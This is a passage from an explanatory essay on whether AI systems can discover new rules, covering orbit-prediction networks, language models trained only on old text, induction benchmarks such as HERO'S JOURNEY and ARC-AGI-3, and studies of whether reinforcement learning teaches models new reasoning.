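In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. These models had certainly read Newton's law, so knowing a law and recognising where it applies are different abilities. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

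### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the network failed to learn Newton's law and how to correct this. It attributes the failure to three features of the network's design.

The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, but small errors then built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

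Their network now predicted orbits well, but it still had no precise representation of the force. The last change was to let it see only two past positions instead of 100. In Newton's mechanics, for a short time step Δt, two positions are enough to find the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network has both positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

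Liu and colleagues checked which of these the networks did by trying to calculate the relevant quantities from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula. A score of 1 means the formula recovers the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Score for the force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that good prediction forces a network to find the underlying law, since the network that predicted better represented the force less precisely. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* mentions a similar case from human science, the optics of Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham, which described the bending of light successfully but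 rested on a wrong theory of vision.

However, the same result counts against critics who say that machine learning finds no rules. "Planets move in ellipses" is a rule, and Kepler is famous for discovering it. The network found a real regularity sufficient for its task, though not the one the researchers had in mind.

The repair assumed that the near future depends only on the recent past, a general assumption that physicists use in many fields and that isn't specific to gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation only after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Still, Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two. They also gave every sun in their data the same mass. In the original data the masses differed, so the same repair would have failed there without a longer memory, because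 finding the sun's mass requires measuring an acceleration, which takes at least three positions.

Liu and colleagues also had to know about forces already to search for one in their network. The network computes a force, but it doesn't output a law. They speculate that a network with the right mechanism would handle situations far outside its training data, where fitting a curve would fail.

Someone who accepts Sutskever's claim can reply that planetary orbits are too narrow a test. Ellipses are enough if all the data are orbits. If the data also included cannonballs, tides and colliding stars, a separate rule for each would take up more room than one law for all. DreamCoder, for example, used one inverse-square pattern for both gravitation and electric force. The reply is reasonable, because language models are trained on text far more varied than a list of orbits. But it weakens the claim,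 because success then depends on whether the data are varied enough and whether the network's biases favour the shared law.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, based on the same example Zahavy uses. Researchers would give a model only what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Einstein had little data to work from, unlike the networks in the orbit experiments. Coming up with general relativity would be a change of framework, the highest of the four degrees of novelty. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and gives no example of an AI discovery in the last group.

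The model would have earlier work to build on. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that someone in a small closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

Several groups have trained language models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others. The table includes a small modern model, Qwen3-4B. The science questions come from a multiple-choice set for schoolchildren, most with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. For the last column, a model had to describe a historical event from before its cutoff and give the right year.

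| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

None of the three models trained on old text is well suited to Hassabis's test. Talkie-1930 is the most capable, but its cutoff is 15 years after general relativity. GPT-1900 would have to discover special relativity first. TypewriterLM has nearly the right cutoff, and Luo and colleagues mention the test as one reason to build such models. But TypewriterLM scores barely above chance on hard questions for schoolchildren, so there is little point in testing whether it can produce a new theory of gravity.

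The main obstacle is the small amount of text. TypewriterLM's collection has about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while developers train modern models on trillions. Nearly 98% of it comes from Harvard Library books, and only 0.13% comes from the Royal Society's scientific papers. The collection is entirely in English, and Einstein published in German, so it probably lacks the papers that a physicist in 1911 would have started from.

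Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. Talkie-1930 correctly identified the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated text. Library catalogues may list a journal under the year it began, so later volumes can pass the date filter. *Nature*, for example, began in 1869 and devoted an issue to relativity in 1921. If the training text included that volume under the date 1869, a model that had read about relativity could appear to have discovered it.

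Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model answer questions, is another source of leaks. GPT-1900 learned from answers written by modern language models, and Talkie-1930's developers used feedback from modern AI. Even answers without modern facts can pass on modern ways of thinking. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers that used words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words, but they still used a modern model to write some of the questions.

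Results also depend on how a model has to answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about how people wrote and thought between 1831 and 1930. Talkie-1930 did best when models were scored on the probability they gave to authentic answers from the period. But when the models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text did much worse than commercial models. Similarly, a model trained only on old text might choose general relativity from a list of rival theories but never propose it. That would be a partial success worth testing for separately.

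If a small model trained on old text fails the test, that is weak evidence about what larger models could do. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed it, despite having better access to the literature. A success would count only if the researchers ruled out leaks by searching the training text and repeating the test with different prompts.

Easier versions of the test would tell researchers more about today's models trained on old text. Researchers could remove a modest nineteenth-century discovery from the text, check that the model understands it when it is explained, and then see whether the model can find it unaided. If larger models found harder discoveries, that trend would be evidence that models can form new rules, even if none had yet reached general relativity. If models could follow every explanation but never found anything themselves, the critics' case would be much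 stronger than it is now.

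## Tests that hide or change the rule

The main problem with testing models trained on old text is that the text may already contain the rule. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the rule themselves. Some tests hide the invented rule and show the model only its effects. Others change a familiar rule, as in Fagan's example of a Go champion who beats AlphaGo by changing where players can capture pieces.

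Fagan's claim is narrower than his example suggests. He concludes only that no machine will predict everything. He allows that a machine may sometimes discover the variables it was missing and devise its own experiments, but he expects open, fast-moving fields to "befuddle" machine learning. AlphaGo suits his argument because only retraining can change how it evaluates positions. A language model can also pick up a rule from its prompt, without retraining, and researchers can measure how well.

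### A hidden rule in a text adventure

HERO'S JOURNEY, a test by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is a text adventure in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger or captain, and a role, such as prophet or berserker. These determine what the warrior must do, but the game never explains how. The model reads accounts of earlier warriors who defeated other guardians, mixed with four accounts that follow no pattern. Unlike Wason's students, it can't choose its examples. It then faces a guardian with a new combination of class and role, and has to buy the right weapon, travel and fight, in the right order.

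In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which weapon works. In the other four, it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion, and whether this comes before or after buying the weapon. Both groups use the same four forms of rule.

| Form of rule | Weapon tasks | Extra-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add to the weapon's size | Class and role each add to the number of rituals |
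| Compositional | Class sets the size, role sets the colour | Class sets the action, role sets when it happens |
| Conditional | Role sets the size for some classes and the colour for others | Role sets the action for some classes and its timing for others |
| Override | Class sets the size, but one role always needs the same weapon | Class sets the step, but one role always needs the same step |

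Many earlier tests gave examples that fitted several rules, so a "wrong" answer could follow from a perfectly good rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore chose examples that suffice to fix the intended rule. Take the additive weapon task, and suppose the model has seen only these two cases:

ranger + prophet = size 4

merchant + berserker = size 2

It can't work out what a ranger who is a berserker needs, because the two cases have nothing in common. A third case, merchant + prophet = size 3, connects them. The answer is then 4 − 3 + 2 = 3.

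But the examples suffice only for a learner that expects a rule of the right form. The three cases don't rule out that a ranger who is a berserker is an exception, as in the override tasks. This is Goodman's problem again, and careful test design can't remove it.

A model could also succeed by trying every weapon, so the score takes account of the number of attempts. If trying everything would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, then

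efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt gives 1, on the second 0.375, on the third about 0.17 and on the fifth 0. (Zheng and colleagues' worked example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which doesn't follow from their formula.) They multiply the average efficiency by the share of guardians defeated. They also ask each model to state the rule in words, and a language model grades the statement. Its grades agreed with those of two human graders about as well as the humans' grades agreed with each other.

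On average, people beat the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 13 percentage points on efficient success and by 30 on stating the rule. The published scores, where 1 is perfect, give more detail when averaged over each group of four tasks.

| | Efficient success, weapons | Efficient success, extra steps | Stating the rule, weapons | Stating the rule, extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
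| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

People led in efficient success only because of the extra-step tasks. On the weapon tasks, two models did slightly better than people, although people were much better at stating the rule.

I wouldn't read much into the exact size of these gaps. Only seven people took part, two linguists and five crowdworkers, and they tried one version of each task, while the models tried 20. Several of the models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, are small versions of more capable systems. Zheng and colleagues also limited each response to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which leaves little room for written reasoning. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 could do.

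### Right answers without the rule

The test is more informative about how models reach their answers. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of useful examples GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B saw, from none to twice the number needed to determine the rule. In several tasks, success rose until the models had enough examples, then levelled off. This is good evidence that they were using the rule, because if they had simply benefited from more examples, doubling the number should have helped again.

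In the conditional weapon task, however, the models' success peaked when they had only some of the examples, then fell as they got more. With few examples, the right weapon was often one of a handful the model had already seen. If it had seen three different weapons and one of them was right, copying one at random would work a third of the time. The models' success followed this guessing rate more closely than the amount of information the examples gave about the rule.

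Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for efficient success on the override weapon task and zero for stating the rule. It may have copied from the examples, or it may have followed a rule it couldn't put into words, as the network that learned clock addition did. Either explanation would fit these scores. In people, stating the rule and acting on it were much more closely linked.

Jiachun Li and colleagues reported a similar split in *MIRAGE* (2025). According to Zheng and colleagues, models in that study often gave correct outputs without working out the underlying rule. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the finding that models mostly match a new case to the nearest example. Suppose one example turns the list 3, 5, 8 into 5, 8, 3. A model can handle 3, 5, 9 by imitating that example, but imitation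 helps less with a list of ten words. Tests whose new cases resemble the examples can therefore make a model look better at finding rules than it is.

Part of what looks like a failure to find the rule is a failure to carry it out. GPT-5.4-mini scored 27 points higher when Zheng and colleagues asked it simply to name the right extra step than when it had to play through the adventure. Using made-up names, such as "krev" in place of "ranger", made almost no difference to this model, which suggests that it wasn't relying on familiar associations.

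Better prompts also helped on the weapon tasks. One method has the model propose a rule, work out what the rule predicts and revise it when the predictions fail. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's efficient success on the additive weapon task from 0.65 to 0.82. A related method raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, another small model, from 0.42 to 0.87 on the compositional weapon task. Neither method reliably improved results on the extra-step tasks.

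### Training models to look for rules

A prompt can only bring out an ability the model already has. Developers can also train an ability, as they have trained models to solve mathematics problems. Induction is harder to train because there is usually no answer key that gives the right rule for a set of examples.

Wang and colleagues split the work between two copies of a model. The first copy sees the examples but not the question, and writes down a rule, a procedure for applying it and a note on where it applies. The second copy answers the question using what the first has written. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the first copy more likely to write similar rules. The second copy never changes, so the answers can improve only if the first copy writes something more useful.

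They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it on types of task that the training did not include. Before this training, it got 53.3% of the answers right when it answered directly from the examples, and 38.3% when it was asked to write a rule first. Even GPT-5 fell from 73.7% to 61.7% when asked to do the same. After training, Qwen3-4B got 63.0% right when it wrote a rule first. In a separate comparison, its rules led to more right answers than those of a model with eight times as many weights that had not had this training.

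Wang and colleagues then removed one of the three examples at a time and checked how much the written rule changed. The rule changed much less after training, which they take as evidence that the model was combining the examples instead of copying one of them. But a rule vague enough to fit almost anything would also change little. The better evidence is that leaving the rule out of the instructions reduced the score from 63.0% to 39.7%. The test tasks came from a public collection, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining.

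*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) covers problems where the evidence is too weak to settle the answer. A typical problem describes a few matches between athletes, and the task is to judge how strong one of them is. A large language model writes the problem and a program that represents the problem's assumptions, such as that stronger athletes usually win. Running the program gives a probability for every possible answer. The researchers then trained two small models on about 15,000 scenarios to reproduce these probabilities.

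After training, the models came closer to the programs' answers, even for patterns of evidence they hadn't seen in training, such as an athlete who wins consistently but loses once. Their estimates also moved closer to people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model without this training, did worse than one of the small models had done before training. But the programs' answers depend on assumptions that a language model wrote into them, so Gemini's errors may partly reflect different but reasonable assumptions. The training taught the models to weigh evidence within a given type of situation, not to come up with a new type.

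The philosophical argument that deduction, induction and abduction are separate also has testable consequences. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one kind of reasoning at a time. The deduction task was to find values that make a logical formula true, the induction task was to continue a number sequence, and the abduction task was to work backwards from a goal to facts that would make it true.

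Training on deduction alone improved the induction results in nine of 16 comparisons. Training on abduction helped the other two kinds least often. This transfer is patchy, but it would be hard to explain if the three kinds of inference had nothing in common. The abduction task is very limited, though, because the researchers supply all the formulas and possible facts, and a model only has to search among given hypotheses. Larson would say that this is not abduction.

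### When a familiar rule changes

An old rule can get in the way of a new one. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by giving GPT-4 and other models of the time familiar tasks with altered rules. One task was addition in base nine, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. The sum 14 + 27 is then 42, because 4 + 7 makes eleven, which is one nine and two ones. Another was chess with the knights and bishops starting on each other's squares. The models generally did better than chance, but much worse than under the normal rules.

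The prompts for these models described what had changed. A learner may also have to notice the change by itself, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to study people. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number of symbols and hears only whether each choice was right. Once they have found the rule, the tester changes it without warning. Some patients with brain damage keep using the old rule long after it has stopped working.

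Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave this test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. When the models reasoned step by step about cards described in text, they matched or beat people, but the results depended heavily on the prompt and on whether the cards were presented as text or pictures. Unlike Fagan's AlphaGo, these models dropped one rule and found another without retraining. But the test is famous, so descriptions of it in the training data may have prepared the models for the switch, and there are only three rules to choose from.

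### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that the skills a system already has are a poor measure of its intelligence, because enough training can produce a high score on any fixed task. He proposes measuring how efficiently the system learns new skills. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles for this purpose, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

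*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private set of these puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026. A second set, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind, but at least two members of the public solved each one without training.

These puzzles hide only the rule, but the third test also hides the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents small turn-based games without instructions. In an invented example, the screen contains a blue square, some grey blocks, a red patch and a red frame. When the player presses a key, the square moves. It can't pass through the grey blocks, and it turns red when it crosses the red patch. Entering the frame ends the level only if the square is red. The next level might add a second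 patch that turns the square green, so the player has to plan a route.

The player has to discover what the keys do, what the objects do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities this requires: exploring, building a model of the game, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it. The games rely only on what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, basic notions such as objects and numbers, not language or facts about the world. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize also keeps some games hidden so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

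The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count, so thinking between moves does not lower the score. Using fewer actions than people earns no bonus, as The Decoder explains, and later levels count for more because they require a deeper understanding of the game. At launch, the foundation planned to stop a model after five times as many actions as people had needed. A low score can therefore mean that the model solved no levels or solved them very inefficiently.

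The test came out in March 2026, and the April revision of Henry and colleagues' paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 the top score on this measure, 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### One model, two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses earlier parts of the game when the record gets too long.

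OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. With the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra's results depend on the harness far more than on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allow. The costs are for running the whole test.

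| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning usually costs more. Here it costs less, because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves.

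Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that other developers can't use the harness behind the 99.9%. That is a good reason to compare companies by their Standard scores. ARC Prize excluded special harnesses from its official leaderboard at launch because a harness can also contain human knowledge about the games. For example, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers already knew.

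The Provider Adapter doesn't seem to have this fault. ARC Prize says it preserves what the model itself has worked out and adds no hints about the game. People who play the games also remember what they were just thinking. The 99.9% is therefore the better figure for the narrower question of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules. Much of the difference between the scores reflects how well the model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

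Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so blind trial and error can't explain its success. ARC Prize found that Astra built compact models of unfamiliar games, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning. Astra therefore both stated and followed rules, which the models in HERO'S JOURNEY often failed to do.

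Other systems use ordinary programs for the same purpose. The entry that won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition uses a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts competition entries in a separate category because their designers built them for this test.

### How new the rules are

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize disagrees. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and Astra has met the efficiency part of that standard in only one kind of game. According to Live Science, the foundation also stresses that the games are closed and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result.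 Outside such games, evidence is noisy and there may be no level to complete.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. Hiding them prevents a developer from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar games. A model trained that way would have a strong inductive bias, because it would have learned what such games tend to be like. This could explain part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. The success would still have value, because the model would have to find the particular rules of each new game, but the ability might not carry over to problems of a different kind.

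Even so, these results count against the claim that a trained system fails whenever it meets a rule that was not in its training data. Astra learned games with new rules, without instructions or retraining. Fagan can reply that Go and these games are closed worlds, where he expected machines to do well, but his own example of failure was a closed world with a changed rule.

Of the four degrees of novelty, the sports problems mostly require fitting a quantity within a known kind of rule. HERO'S JOURNEY requires composition, since the model has already learned about sizes, colours and the order of events. ARC-AGI-3 also mostly requires composition, because its designers built the games from basic notions that people already have. Astra's shorthand is probably composition as well, like the functions in DreamCoder's library.

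None of the tests requires a change of framework. Their designers chose problems that people can solve without special training, which makes it easy to compare models with people but limits how difficult the rules can be. A model could solve every problem and still be unable to find a rule that took physicists decades to find.

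## Learning by trial against an automatic check

GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games by trying moves and seeing what happened. In reinforcement learning, a system also learns from the results of its own trials, which don't exist until the system produces them. This counts against Felin and Holweg's claim that AI is backward-looking because it learns from past data.

This kind of learning is also a problem for Neumann's premise that today's AI has only induction. Nielson and Elton described even ordinary training as guessing and testing, but that training varies only the weights and leaves the data unchanged. A system that learns by trial also creates new examples, some of which may be better than any a person has supplied.

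### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo, the program that beat Ke Jie, first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by repeating four steps.

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and picks a move.
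3. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the moves the search picked and the final result.

AlphaZero's first games were close to random because its network started with random weights. But looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network would choose by itself, so the network usually had better moves to imitate. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player at Go and chess, using strategies that nobody had shown it.

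If Ke Jie changed the capture rule, as in Fagan's example, AlphaZero would still have to retrain. But nobody would have to wait for people to play and record games under the new rule. The programmers could enter the rule and let AlphaZero play.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect this approach to work far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience instead of human data. The Decoder connects the essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that the biggest advances in AI came from using large amounts of computing power and building in little human knowledge.

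Sutton agrees with the critics that language models trained on human text and images still can't generate new knowledge through experience, as an infant does when it examines its toys (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). He concludes that AI needs a different source of data, whereas the critics conclude that machine learning has reached a limit.

AlphaZero is weak evidence for the essay's forecast. Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate, so AlphaZero could play millions of games and the computer could always determine who had won. Few other activities can be simulated and scored this exactly.

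### Pass@k and the case for sharpening

In mathematics and programming, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, or run the model's code on test cases. Developers have used such checks to train language models by reinforcement learning, and many hoped that the models would discover new strategies, as AlphaZero had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the models don't discover new strategies this way.

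Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the model before reinforcement learning (the base model) solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

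| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 50% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50% |

The trained model is far better than the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both get many attempts. Training has made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but it has lost some rarer ones.

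Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights beat its trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. On another, the base model could solve almost every problem the trained model could. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, to rule out lucky guesses, and found that most of these problems had at least one answer reached by valid reasoning.

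They got a different result with distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation raised pass@k even for large k, so the weaker model was learning to do something new, but only because the stronger model could already do it.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning can have trouble with problems the base model never solves. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The change to the weights depends on

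advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (In practice, a tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, which are the ones where it most needs a new idea.

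Cai and colleagues got around this by giving the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. As with distillation, though, the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher.

### What a falling pass@k leaves open

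A lower pass@k at large k doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because it may have learned to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

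The researchers blame the losses on training too much on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the success rate per attempt is 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. They used rewards of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, so the model could still learn what to avoid from failed attempts.

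There is also a problem with saying that the base model "could already" solve something. A player who moves at random could in principle play a perfect game of Go, but that doesn't mean AlphaZero, which started from random play, only sharpened an ability it already had. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually include every solution, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This is a fair reply for the problems they tested, but it still treats a solution the model finds once in a thousand attempts as one it already has. Fodor similarly treated every concept a mind could express as one it already possessed.

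Sharpening can also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve it 73% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. But this calculation assumes that the model can combine the steps it has learned, which researchers have had to test.

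### Chaining functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function, func_16, removes adjacent duplicates, so "aab" becomes "ab", and another, func_15, puts marks around every letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aab" into "«a»«b»", but the reverse order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

The researchers first taught a small Llama model what each function does. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' meaningless names, and the reward depended only on whether its final answer was right. The table shows results for chains of functions that the second stage had left out.

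| Second stage of training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers for chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

Practice with single functions was not enough, but practice with chains of two functions also helped with longer chains. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the base model grew from four percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. With sharpening alone, the lead would have shrunk, as it did on the easier problems.

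The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after reinforcement learning on the string functions alone. A model that had learned to chain string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely.

Other studies show that this result depends on the task and the training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into pairs for training, which raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had already seen examples of chains of two. Without those examples, the model learned nothing about chaining, even though it could do each part. Yuan and colleagues' model may have had an easier start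 because it practised on chains of two, which it could sometimes solve.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of models' answers to Countdown puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the models could reuse parts in new arrangements, handling more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They still had much more trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)).

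### From zero to a working procedure

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn something it never gets right at the start. Their test, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The model must write a sorting program in a language the researchers invented. In one group of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

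A Qwen3 model with four billion weights solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only perfect programs had no effect, because there were none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Fewer than 1% of the model's programs were perfect even then, but those were enough for the researchers to go back to rewarding only perfect ones. Almost nothing changed for about 450 training steps. Then the model suddenly found the strategy and went on to solve nearly all the puzzles, including ones it hadn't trained on.

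This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. The result is hard to describe as sharpening, because 128 attempts at each puzzle had all failed. But the method failed on a harder group of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model never wrote a perfect program. The researchers also had to design the partial credit, from which the model could learn which failures were nearly right.

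DELTA also uses Boden's three types of creativity to test how far learned skills extend. A model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes.

| Type of new problem | Example | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Harder versions of the same simulation | 50–75% on easy versions, below 10% on hard ones |
| Combinational | A box that both rotates and moves | about 60–70% |
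| Transformational | A starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics test that Sun also worked on, gave a more negative result. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but the models could rarely combine two skills in one solution, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a program can include both pieces of code. A mathematics problem may need an extra idea to connect the two skills.

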